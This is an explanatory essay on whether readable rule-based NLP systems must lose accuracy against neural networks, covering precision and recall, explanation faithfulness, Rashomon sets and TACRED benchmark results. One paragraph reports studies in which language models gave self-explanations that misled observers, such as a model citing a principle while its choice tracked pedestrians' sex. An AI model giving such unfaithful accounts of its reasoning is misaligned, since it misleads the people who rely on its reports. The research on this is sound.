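# The accuracy-versus-transparency trade-off in NLP: rules, neural networks and hybrids

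## Rules, neural networks and how their accuracy is measured

Information extraction turns running text into structured data, such as names, facts and values, that a program can store in a database. Text classification gives a whole text one label from a fixed set. People have built programs for both tasks mainly by writing rules or training neural networks. Rules are explicit patterns over words and grammar that a person can read and change. Neural networks learn from examples and store the result as millions of numerical weights. Networks usually find more of the right answers, but nobody can tell by reading the weights why a network gave a particular answer. This has led to the common belief in a trade-off between accuracy and transparency, though Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that the trade-off is necessary.

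A short news report on air fares, discussed in *Information Extraction*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025), illustrates three of the tasks. United Airlines has raised its fares by $6 per round trip, American Airlines has matched the increase, and a spokesman, Tim Wagner, confirms it. Named entity recognition finds names in the text and tags each with a type, such as organisation for "United Airlines" and person for "Tim Wagner". Relation classification determines which relation, if any, a sentence states between two marked entities, here that American Airlines employs Tim Wagner. Value extraction fills slots in a form, here the amount ($6) and the date the increase took effect (the report gives only "Thursday", so the program has to work out the calendar date). For text classification, Ross (2025), in a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, gives the example of a spam filter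 that labels any message containing "Viagra", "Sildenafil" or "Cialis" as spam.

These tasks differ in how much the wording can vary. Manning's lecture slides on information extraction include a one-line pattern for American phone numbers that matches little more than an optional area code, three digits, an optional separator and four digits. It usually works because phone numbers are written in only a few ways, whereas people often express the same relation in different words.

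### One rule and two sentences

Vacareanu, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Best of Both Worlds*, give this rule for the relation between an organisation and its founder:

`[ne=per]+ <nsubj founded >dobj [ne=org]+`

It reads left to right. The first bracket stands for one or more words that an entity tagger has marked as a person. The next part means that this person is the grammatical subject of "founded", and the rest means that the direct object of "founded" is an organisation. A parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammar, supplies the links between the words. The rule engine then checks whether the sentence contains exactly this path.

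A rule that requires the verb "founded", with the founder as its subject and the company as its object, matches "Bill Gates founded Microsoft". It misses "Bill Gates is the founder of Microsoft", which reports the same fact, because "founded" is absent and "Microsoft" is attached to the noun "founder" by "of". It also misses "Microsoft was founded by Bill Gates", which contains the verb, because Gates is no longer the subject.

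That miss explains most of the reputation of rules. The rule requires a person, an organisation, one particular verb and two particular grammatical links, and most sentences that meet these conditions do report a founding. ("Nobody believes that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft" is an exception.) But the conditions also exclude every other way of stating the fact, such as with "started", "set up", "co-founder" or "brainchild". Jurafsky and Martin accordingly describe hand-built patterns as high in precision and often low in recall, which roughly means that they are usually right when they match but often fail to match. They add that writing a pattern for every phrasing takes a lot of work. Ross makes the same complaint about lists of keywords.

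Rules are not inherently precise, though. If the founder rule required only a person and an organisation in the same sentence, it would match nearly all the founders, but also employees, critics and customers.

A neural classifier computes a score for each relation instead of checking for the word "founded". In the typical design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, an encoder (a network such as BERT that has already learned from a large amount of text) turns the sentence into a vector *h*, a list of several hundred numbers. A final layer has a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* for each relation and computes the score *w · h + b*. The classifier chooses the relation with the highest score. If the two Gates sentences have vectors *h*₁ and *h*₂, their scores for the founder relation differ by *w · (h₁ − h₂)*, which is small when the vectors are close together. The vectors tend to be close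 because "founded" and "founder" appear in similar contexts in the text the encoder learned from. The two sentences therefore tend to get the same label, even though they share no main verb.

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, *u · v* / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Vacareanu and colleagues trained a network to produce such vectors for both rules and sentences. "John got his degree from Oxford" scores 0.82 against a rule built on the words "graduated from", and a sentence that calls Sofia Coppola the "daughter of" Francis Ford Coppola scores 0.83 against a rule built on the word "son". They present the Coppola score as a success, which it is for a general parent-and-child relation. But the match would be wrong for someone who wanted only sons, and they could not correct it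 by editing a line in the network.

The field moved from patterns to neural networks over roughly 25 years. In 1992 Marti Hearst showed that a few patterns of the form "X such as Y" let a program infer from "red algae such as Gelidium" that Gelidium is a kind of red alga. A year later, Ellen Riloff's AutoSlog learned extraction patterns for particular domains. Later systems used patterns to find new pairs of entities, then used those pairs to find new patterns, and repeated the process. In named entity recognition, statistical models that learn from labelled text arrived in the late 1990s. Neural methods followed from 2011, first convolutional networks, then recurrent networks and finally transformers such as BERT, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) recount in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*. The same chapter notes that commercial systems often still combine lists and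 rules with a little machine learning.

### Precision, recall, F1 and coverage

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is a poor measure of information extraction because most text contains nothing the user is looking for. TACRED, a standard relation classification dataset of 106,264 labelled examples, covers 41 relations, but about 80% of its examples are labelled "no relation". A program that always gives that answer would be about 80% accurate without finding a single relation.

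Researchers therefore use two other measures. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the model finds. A chapter in the *Handbook of Natural Language Processing* compares them to the courtroom oath: the whole truth is 100% recall, and nothing but the truth is 100% precision. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

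In an experiment where a program derived each rule from a single example sentence, the strict rules of Vacareanu and colleagues reached a precision of 51.35% and a recall of 2.94%. That gives

F1 = 2 × 0.5135 × 0.0294 / (0.5135 + 0.0294) = 0.0302 / 0.5429 = 0.0556, or 5.56%.

The ordinary average of precision and recall would be about 27%. F1 is their harmonic mean, which can never exceed twice the smaller figure, so here it depends almost entirely on recall. With perfect precision and the same recall, F1 would rise only to 5.7%.

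The same researchers also tested a baseline with the opposite failing. It ignores the words and goes by the types of the two entities, much like the stripped-down founder rule above. Its recall was 91.02%, its precision 5.70% and its F1 10.73%. This F1 is nearly twice that of the strict rules, but the baseline gives more than sixteen wrong answers for each right one, while the strict rules give about one. An analyst who must act on every answer would surely prefer the rules, though someone who wants a long list of candidates to sift might not. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight whether or not the user does, and a gap in F1 between rules and a network can come almost entirely from the rules' lower recall, so it helps to look at both measures before deciding what the readable model has lost.

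Coverage is the share of inputs that at least one rule matches, rightly or wrongly. It can differ from recall, although Ross treats the two as synonyms. Suppose that 50 sentences out of 1,000 report a founding, and that a set of rules matches 20 sentences, 18 of them correctly. Coverage is 2%, precision 90% and recall 36%. Even a perfect set of rules would match only 5% of the sentences, so low coverage is not in itself a defect here. But when every text needs a label, as when a newspaper sorts its articles by topic, the builders have to add a default label or a second model for the texts that no rule matches.

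### Two meanings of generalisation

Papers on both sides of this debate say that networks "generalise" and rules do not, or sometimes the reverse. The word covers two abilities.

One is to recognise new wordings of a known class. In the founder example, the phrasing changes but the class does not, so the strict rule misses the new wording, while the network has a good chance of recognising it.

The other is to cope with new classes or new domains, and here the advantage of networks is less plain. A classifier with a final layer for 42 labels has no output for a forty-third, so its builders must collect examples and train it again. Moving to another sort of text can hurt as well. Jurafsky and Martin report high accuracy for supervised systems when the test text resembles the training text and there are enough hand-labelled examples, but they call the same systems brittle because they transfer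 badly to other genres. The founder rule is no better at this by itself, since it contributes nothing to finding spouses. Still, a person can write a spouse rule after seeing one sentence. (Large language models blur the picture. They can take a new class from a written instruction, with no new final layer and no retraining.)

Some benchmarks are designed to test whether a system can handle new classes. *Learning to Generate Rules for Realistic Few-Shot Relation Classification* (Singh and Blanco, 2024) uses a version of TACRED whose test relations do not appear in the training data. In the ordinary TACRED, training and test share relations, so a high score is mostly evidence that a system can handle new wordings of relations it has already seen.

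### Transparency and explanations after the fact

A model is transparent if a person can trace a decision to the parts of the model that actually produced it. When the founder rule matches, the trace consists only of the rule and the person, verb and organisation it matched. Deleting the rule removes the answer unless another rule also matches.

However, the trace does not extend to the entity tagger and parser that the founder rule depends on, which are usually trained models themselves. If the tagger fails to mark "Microsoft" as an organisation, the rule will not match, and nothing in the rule shows why the tagger failed. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) argues similarly that models designed to be readable are often readable only in part. Its example is attention, the weights with which a network combines its internal representations of the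 words. Earlier layers have already mixed the words together by the time these weights apply, so the weights do not necessarily show which words mattered, although researchers long read them that way.

The alternative, called post-hoc explanation, is to keep an opaque model and explain its decisions afterwards. One well-known method is LIME, which Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha (2022) describe in *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models*. For the sentence "Bill Gates is the founder of Microsoft", LIME would make many copies with some words missing and run the network on each. It would then fit a simple model to the network's answers, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. If the answer changes whenever "founder" is missing, the simple model gives "founder" a large weight, and that weight serves as the explanation.

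The simple model used to explain a program can match its outputs without computing them the same way. Rudin illustrates this with programs that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose such a program uses age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a simple model that uses race could reproduce most of the program's predictions and "explain" one of them by the fact that the person is black. The model's fidelity, the rate at which its outputs agree with the program's, would be high, but it would give a false account of what the program computes.

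Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Neither property guarantees the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would not reflect how the system works. People's approval therefore does not show that an explanation is faithful. They add that a designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable also needs to be checked.

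Language models can now write fluent explanations of their own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithful these explanations are. In the study, 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, classified short written cases (patients, employees, traffic dilemmas) and explained each answer. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, so they do contain information about the models. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive straight on into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes of the pedestrians were swapped.

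Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten smaller, older models for a minimal edit to a text that would reverse the model's own prediction. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. Prompting a model to list its reasons first shifted its edits towards words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but made the edits less likely to reverse the prediction. The explanations became more plausible but less faithful, two qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing. Training may help. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, improved faithfulness on three classification tasks by training models on explanations that were likely to be faithful. A self-explanation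 is therefore useful evidence about a model, but someone still has to check it against the model's behaviour, whereas a matched rule is part of the mechanism itself.

### Pliability

People who read a model often also want to repair it. A model is pliable if a person can change one part of its behaviour without retraining the model or affecting the rest of its behaviour. Vacareanu and colleagues credit the term "pliability" to Dayne Freitag, who introduced it in a panel discussion at a 2022 workshop on pattern-based methods.

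The missed sentence about Bill Gates shows what it amounts to. One more rule repairs the miss:

`[ne=per]+ <nsubj founder >nmod_of [ne=org]+`

This matches a person who is the subject of "founder", where "of" links "founder" to an organisation. The old rule and the rules for every other relation stay the same. To repair a trained network, its builders would typically add examples and train it further, which changes weights that all the relations share and may change answers that were right before. A post-hoc explanation could show that the network put too much weight on "son", but it would not provide a way to reduce that weight without affecting anything else.

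Whether editing the rules for one relation affects the results for another depends on how the engine resolves conflicts between rules. Vacareanu and colleagues describe an earlier system, OdinSynth, that chooses the relation with the most matching rules. In such a system, if a sentence mentions both founding and employment and matches two sound employment rules, adding three founder rules that also match could change the result from employment to founder, even though no employment rule had changed.

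## Theoretical arguments: does a readable model have to lose accuracy?

The founder rule is easy to read and repair, but it misses many of the sentences it should find. A longer or better list of rules might find as many as a network does, so this one rule does not show that every readable model must miss them.

The best-known picture of the trade-off is a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The chart appeared in a 2016 call for proposals on explainable AI and shows the accuracy of learning algorithms falling smoothly as their explainability rises. Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that a fair experiment could produce it, because the experiment would have to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Anyone can create such a curve by removing parts of a complex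 model until its accuracy drops, but people do not build readable models that way. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, still includes a chart with the same slope.

### Rudin's case and its limits

Rudin uses the word "myth", but she claims only that the trade-off is not necessary and that it is usually absent when the data form a table whose columns each mean something, such as age or number of past arrests. On such data, after some preprocessing, she often sees no significant difference in performance between deep networks and much simpler models, such as short lists of rules.

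One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS can take more than 130 inputs, but three rules do about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, though. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and she thinks the formula would be readable if the company published it.

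Her second argument is that a readable model can improve accuracy over the whole process of working with data, because people can find problems by reading it. Rudin took part in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark with fixed data does not measure this gain. The most accurate models in the end were small and had meaningful features. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) conclude that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off when the full process is counted. They grant that engineers may also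 be able to learn from the errors of an opaque model, but say this is much harder.

Rudin and colleagues concede that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be sparse (limited to a few rules or features), and especially when it has to be extremely small. However, some of the apparent loss of accuracy comes from poor search. On a small classic test problem, the 1984 algorithm built a tree with 16 end points that got 69.4% of the test cases right. A newer algorithm, which looks for the best balance of accuracy and size, found a tree with nine end points that got 73.2% right. Better search takes computing time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables and found that those that explicitly optimise for sparsity take significantly longer to train.

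For text, the most important limit on the argument is that it applies to data whose individual features are meaningful. Rudin and colleagues contrast tables with "raw" data, namely images, sound and text, in which a single pixel or word is not useful on its own. They accept that neural networks currently have the advantage on raw data. There, they change what counts as readable, proposing networks whose intermediate steps a person can inspect instead of a list of rules. Rudin describes one that recognises a clay-colored sparrow by comparing the head, throat and feathers in a photograph with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. It is about as accurate as the network it was built from. But the examples of readable networks that lose no accuracy all come from computer vision, and a network still computes the similarity scores. Rudin's argument is therefore compatible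 with rules being less accurate than networks on text.

### Readability as a constraint on learning

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) gives a definition that makes the dispute easier to handle: a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is readable. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work out what follows. Let *H* be all the models that a learning program could choose, and *R* the part of *H* that people judge to be readable. Because every model in *R* is also in *H*,

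lowest error in *H* ≤ lowest error in *R*.

The best readable model therefore cannot beat the best model overall, which is the true part of the DARPA chart. But a learning program rarely finds the best model. It has to choose on the basis of a limited number of examples, so the error of its choice has two parts:

error of the chosen model = lowest error in the set + extra error from choosing with limited data.

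Restricting the choice to *R* cannot lower the first part, but it may reduce the second, because a smaller set offers fewer chances to fit accidents of the training data. Suppose the best network would be wrong 5% of the time and the best list of rules 8%. With 100 training examples, the extra error might be 10 points for the network and 3 for the rules, so the network would be wrong 15% of the time and the rules 11%. With 100,000 examples, both extra errors might be close to zero, and the network would be more accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that the studies that find a trade-off do not contradict those that find none.

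The inequality also assumes that both models use the same features, so it does not cover cases like Rudin's grid project, where people changed the features after reading the model.

### The Rashomon argument

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) offer an explanation in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* for why an accurate model might also be readable. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman used it for the common situation in which many different models fit the same data about equally well.

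The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss (a measure of error) on the training data is close to the lowest:

{ *f* : loss(*f*) ≤ loss(*f*_best) + θ }

If the best model is wrong on 10% of the training cases and θ is 0.05, the Rashomon set contains every model that is wrong on at most 15% of them. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all possible models that belong to this set.

The simplest version of the argument treats simple models as a random sample of all models. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 models are accurate, that 526 of the 100,000 are simple, and that accuracy is unrelated to simplicity. The chance that none of the 526 simple models is accurate is roughly 0.99 to the power of 526, or half a percent, so a simple and accurate model almost certainly exists. Semenova and colleagues call this case artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random.

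Their more realistic version replaces luck with assumptions:

1. Every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model close to it, whose outputs differ by at most δ.
2. The loss is smooth, so a difference of δ in the outputs changes the loss by at most *K*δ for some constant *K*.
3. The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models, and not only isolated ones.

The simple neighbour of the best model then has a loss of at most loss(*f*_best) + *K*δ. If *K*δ is no larger than θ, this simple model is also in the Rashomon set. A larger set has room for more separate neighbourhoods, each containing another simple model.

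The argument depends mostly on the first assumption. For text, it would mean that every good network has a short list of rules that gives almost the same outputs, which is roughly what the two sides dispute. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

They also measured Rashomon ratios on 38 tabular datasets by sampling decision trees up to seven levels deep. Even on the favourable datasets, only about 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ percent of the trees were accurate. At the higher of these ratios, a random collection would need about 5 × 10³⁹ models to be 99% sure of including an accurate one. Chance alone therefore cannot explain why simple models do well, and something about the data must favour them. Simple models did do well on the favourable datasets, where five algorithms, from logistic regression to large ensembles of trees, scored within about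 five percentage points of each other in training. This suggests an easy practical test of running several standard algorithms and looking for a readable model if they all perform about equally well. The test is not conclusive, because the algorithms also performed similarly on some datasets where the measured ratio was small.

Noise may partly explain why simple models do well on tabular data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier datasets lead to larger Rashomon ratios. Whether a released prisoner will be arrested again depends partly on chance, which limits the accuracy of even a very complex model, so a simple one can match it. A careful reader can usually tell whether a sentence reports the founding of a company, so chance plays a much smaller part in that task. If noise is the main reason simple models do well on tables,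 they should have less of an advantage in information extraction.

### Comparisons on tables

The direct comparisons behind Rudin's view also use tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024; journal version 2026), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. An additive model computes one curve for each feature and adds up the results, so a person can see from each curve what the feature contributes. After 68,500 runs, the researchers found no strict trade-off between performance and readability "for tabular data".

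In other comparisons, readable models are slightly less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, and an additive model did so 90.0% of the time. According to the review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Johansson and colleagues found a limited loss of accuracy on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks when they used single trees and rule lists instead of opaque ensembles.

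Networks have also improved on tabular data since Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they generally have no advantage there. Some are now pretrained on many tables, much as BERT is pretrained on text. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that such networks had a win rate of about 83% against tree ensembles and ordinary networks over 189 tasks, though a win rate doesn't measure how large the margins were. Part of such a model can be made visible with little loss of accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version that predicts with a weighted average of the training labels and displays the weights. It came within 0.2% of the original network's accuracy on 55 datasets, but a network still determines which training cases count as similar.

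### Why text may be different

In a medical table, "number of past strokes" means the same thing in every row, but the contribution of the word "founded" depends on the words around it. It appears in "Bill Gates founded Microsoft" and also in "Microsoft was founded in 1975", which names no founder.

Rudin and colleagues overstate the point a little when they group words with pixels, since a reader can learn a good deal about an email from the word "Cialis" but nothing about a photograph from one pixel. Single words can be quite strong features for detecting spam or sorting news by topic. Extracting relations is harder because the rule has to establish who did what to whom. The founder rule does this with entity types and grammatical links. These are the kind of meaningful features Rudin asks for, but trained models have to supply them.

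The larger difficulty is the number of ways to say the same thing. Suppose that people express one relation in 10,000 wordings and that the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank, so that the second most common wording is half as frequent as the first and the hundredth is a hundredth as frequent. The frequencies of single words roughly follow this pattern. That the wordings of a relation do so is only an assumption for the sake of illustration. The share of sentences that the *k* most common wordings cover is then

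(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000),

where the denominator is about 9.79. With one rule for each wording and no false matches, the results would be:

| Number of rules | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| 100 | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| 1,000 | 76.5% | 86.7% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of rules adds about 23 points of recall. The first ten rules contribute about 3 points each, but rules 101 to 1,000 contribute only about 0.026 points each, and someone still has to write and read them. (Language models can now do much of the writing.)

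How much a short list loses depends heavily on how steeply the frequencies fall. If they fell as 1/rank², ten wordings would cover 94% of the sentences. Phone numbers are probably closer to that case. One rule can also cover several wordings. A founder rule that accepts "started", "established" and "set up" as well as "founded" is hardly longer than one that accepts only "founded". If every rule covered ten wordings, 100 rules could cover the 76.5% of sentences that otherwise take 1,000 rules.

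A program that learns its rules from examples can also miss wordings that the examples lack. Under the original 1/rank assumption, about 41% of new sentences would use a wording absent from 1,000 random examples. A rule that only matches known wordings would fail on all of these sentences. A network may recognise some of them, and a person writing rules can think of wordings that are not in the examples.

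Vitaly Feldman's "long tail" theory, set out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), treats each class as a mixture of many groups, most of them rare. Many of these groups have only one member in a given sample. Together they account for enough future cases that ignoring them raises the error substantially, so a learner has to memorise their labels to get close to the best possible accuracy. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) applies the idea to text, with untypical negative reviews as the rare group. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) points out that the theory depends on few labels being wrong, because the learner cannot distinguish a rare case from a labelling mistake.

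A list of rules can also memorise rare cases, one rule at a time, so none of this proves that rules cannot match a network's accuracy. It does suggest that an accurate list would have to be long.

### Turning a network into rules

Researchers can in fact convert some networks into rules without any loss. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, explain their method with a tiny network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each input is 1 if it is true of the tomato and 0 if not. The network has two hidden units, which simplify to

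*n*₁ = max(0, 3·red + medium + big − 3)

*n*₂ = max(0, red + medium + big − 1)

and it answers "ripe" when *n*₁ + *n*₂ is at least 1. For a big red tomato, both units equal 1 and the answer is "ripe". For a small red one, both are 0. For a yellow one, *n*₁ is 0 whatever the size, and so is *n*₂, because medium and big cannot both be true. The whole network is therefore equivalent to two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or red and big.

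NN2Rules does the same for larger networks. For each unit, it finds the combinations of inputs that make the unit active, and it passes these conditions forward layer by layer to the output. The resulting rule list agrees with the network on every possible input (100% fidelity), so it is equally accurate.

The exact list of rules converted from a network can be very long, though it is not always. Lal and Mithal trained networks with only nine hidden units on four tables. For one table, census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the list had 12,802 rules. Memorising every distinct positive case in the training data would take only 1,793 rules. The list is longer because it also covers combinations that never occurred in the data. For another table, about nursery school admissions, the exact list had 280 rules, against 6,663 for memorisation.

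They then kept only the rules that matched at least one training case. For the income table, this left 553 rules, which agreed with the network on 99.2% of the test cases. The rules were right on 85.1% of the cases, compared with 85.4% for the network and 84.3% for an ordinary decision tree. So most of the original rules contributed almost nothing to accuracy. But the shortened lists could be much less faithful where the network was wrong. On the nursery table, the shortened list agreed with the network on 98.5% of all test cases but on only 53.1% of the network's errors, which someone repairing the network would most want to understand.

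Text allows far more possible inputs than any of these tables. The income table has 108,864 possible combinations of values, while a vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 10⁸⁹ sequences of 20 words. NN2Rules also relies on units that compute weighted sums and set negative results to zero. Transformers such as BERT multiply their internal representations together, so the method can't be applied to them directly. Researchers have used other methods to extract compact rules from some language-model classifiers, but these methods don't guarantee that the rules match the network on every input.

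### Accuracy at a readable size

A rule list of unlimited length can reproduce any classifier by including one rule for every possible text, so the rule-list format does not by itself reduce accuracy. Whether a readable list has to lose accuracy therefore depends on how accurate a list can be while it is still short enough to read.

How short a model needs to be depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Rudin points out that even a long model can provide a short explanation of each decision. A bank might refuse loans under any of several hundred rules, but it needs to show an applicant only the rule that matched, such as a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts. Similarly, a person could trace a single decision through 12,802 rules, but it would be much harder to predict what the whole list will do or find every rule that needs to change.

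Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, prove a general result about size. They ask how large a decision tree must be to imitate a given classifier if it may ask only certain simple yes-or-no questions. Exactly one of three things is true:

- No tree can imitate the classifier to every desired accuracy. If the questions ask only which words a sentence contains, for instance, no tree can distinguish "Google bought Motorola" from "Motorola bought Google".
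- A tree exists for every desired accuracy, but no limit on its size holds for all kinds of data.
- A tree of some fixed maximum depth is enough, whatever the data and the desired accuracy.

The third case promises little for text. If sentences have a maximum length and the tree can test which word is in each position, every classifier falls into this case, because a tree could test every word. Such a tree could be far too large to write down. Bressan and colleagues also do not address how much data or computation finding a good tree would take.

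Theory therefore cannot settle how much accuracy a readable model loses on a particular task. The loss depends on how steeply frequency falls from the most common wordings to the rarest and how many wordings one rule can cover without false matches, both of which vary between relations and text collections. It also depends on how many examples are available and how many rules the model's maintainers can keep track of. Researchers have to measure these things on real text, and a comparison of rules with a network is hard to interpret unless it reports the number of rules along with the F1 score.

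## Benchmark comparisons with thousands of labelled examples

A neural network is most likely to learn rare wordings when it has many labelled examples, so rules should trail networks in accuracy by the most on large benchmarks. TACRED has 68,124 training examples, according to *M-BRe* (2025).

### Hand-written rules against a network

In *It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire*, Tang and Surdeanu (2022) compared hand-written rules with SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, on TACRED and CoNLL04, a dataset whose relations include where people live and whom they work for. They used roughly 300 rules for TACRED, an average of about seven per relation. These rules combined word patterns from the TACRED project with 38 grammatical rules that one of the two researchers wrote.

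| Dataset and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED, hand-written rules | 85.8% | 24.2% | 37.8% |
| TACRED, SpanBERT | 70.0% | 70.2% | 70.1% |
| CoNLL04, hand-written rules | 81.6% | 16.8% | 27.9% |
| CoNLL04, SpanBERT | 81.3% | 71.0% | 75.8% |

The rules were at least as precise as the network on both datasets, so the whole gap in F1 comes from recall. A recall of 24% is also about what a long tail of wordings would predict. If each relation had 10,000 wordings with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, the seven most common would cover 26% of the sentences. (The close match is partly luck, since one rule can cover several wordings.)

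The rules and the networks did not get equal effort. One researcher wrote the CoNLL04 rules in a few hours, while the networks learned from large sets of labelled examples. More time would presumably have raised the rules' recall, though each new rule would probably have added less than the one before.

### Turning a network's explanations into rules

Tang and Surdeanu also tried to extract rules from a network. Their model has a tagger, which marks the words that explain a relation, and a classifier, which predicts the relation. For "John was born in London", the tagger might mark "born" and "in". The classifier averages the vectors of the marked words, joins the result to the vectors for the person and the city, and computes a score for each relation. Another component filters out sentences that state no relation.

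The tagger needs example explanations to learn from, and TACRED has none. When a hand-written rule gives the right relation for a training sentence, the words in the rule count as the explanation. This covers 20.7% of the training examples that state a relation. For the rest, the program tries several markings and keeps the one that gives the correct relation the highest score. Suppose the tagger scores "born" at 0.86 and "in" at 0.25. The program always marks words above 0.8 and never marks words below 0.2, so it marks "born" and tries it with and without "in". If the classifier gives the correct relation a score of 0.8 with "born" alone and 0.5 with "born in", the tagger learns to mark "born" alone.

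Marking words did not lower the network's accuracy. The joint model reached an F1 of 70.5% on TACRED and 79.5% on CoNLL04, against 70.1% and 75.8% for plain SpanBERT. The marks were also fairly plausible. The two researchers marked words in 100 TACRED sentences that no rule had matched, without seeing any program's marks. The model's marks overlapped with theirs at an F1 of 62%, compared with 36% for the best of the other explanation methods and 18% for LIME.

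Tang and Surdeanu call these explanations faithful by design because the classifier uses only the entities and the marked words. That claim is too strong, because SpanBERT has already mixed information from the whole sentence into each word's vector, the same problem that Madsen and colleagues describe for attention. In one error, the model classified Benjamin Chertoff and Michael Chertoff as family, although the sentence said they were not close relatives, and it marked no words except the two names. The researchers had replaced the names with the label "person", so any hint of a family relation must have come through the vectors for the two people.

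To make rules, a program takes the relation and the marked words for each sentence and finds the shortest grammatical path from those words to each entity. From "John's daughter, Emma, likes swimming", it produces a rule that requires the word "daughter" and two people linked to it in the same way as John and Emma. The program skips any sentence that a hand-written rule already matches. It can work from training sentences with their correct labels, or from test sentences with the labels that the network predicts. The results on TACRED were:

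| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 85.9% | 24.2% | 37.8% |
| Rules from training sentences | 49.4% | 30.3% | 37.5% |
| Rules from test sentences | 59.7% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Hand-written rules and rules from test sentences | 65.3% | 71.6% | 68.3% |
| All three sets of rules | 57.4% | 72.0% | 63.9% |
| Joint neural model | 72.0% | 69.1% | 70.5% |

The paper reports that all three rule sets together beat the hand-written rules by 31 points and come within 3 points of the network, but those figures match only the hand-written rules combined with the rules from test sentences. All three sets together beat the hand-written rules by 26 points and stay almost 7 below the network.

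The larger problem is that the program bases its rules for test sentences on the network's own predictions. The network reads a test sentence, predicts a relation and marks some words, and the program then writes a rule that matches that sentence. The program skips sentences that the hand-written rules match, so the score of 68.3% is roughly what one would get by using the hand-written rules where they match and the network's answers everywhere else.

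Tang and Surdeanu disclose this procedure, which uses no human labels from the test set. It could even be useful for a fixed archive, because a person could correct the rules after the network had processed every text once. But it shows only that rules can record a network's predictions on texts it has already processed, not that the same rules would do nearly as well on new texts.

The relevant result for new texts comes from combining the hand-written rules with those from training sentences. The paper gives this combination an F1 of 58.2% and a recall of 63.0%. That recall looks too high, because the two sets find 24.2% and 30.3% of the relations separately and should find at most about 54.5% together. The recall for rules from training and test sentences looks too low, at 40.9%, because the test-sentence rules alone reach 55.0%. The paper probably swapped the two entries. If so, the correct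 F1 is 47.4%, about 10 points better than the hand-written rules and 23 points worse than the network. On CoNLL04, where the entries are consistent, this combination scores 50.8%, 29 points less than the network.

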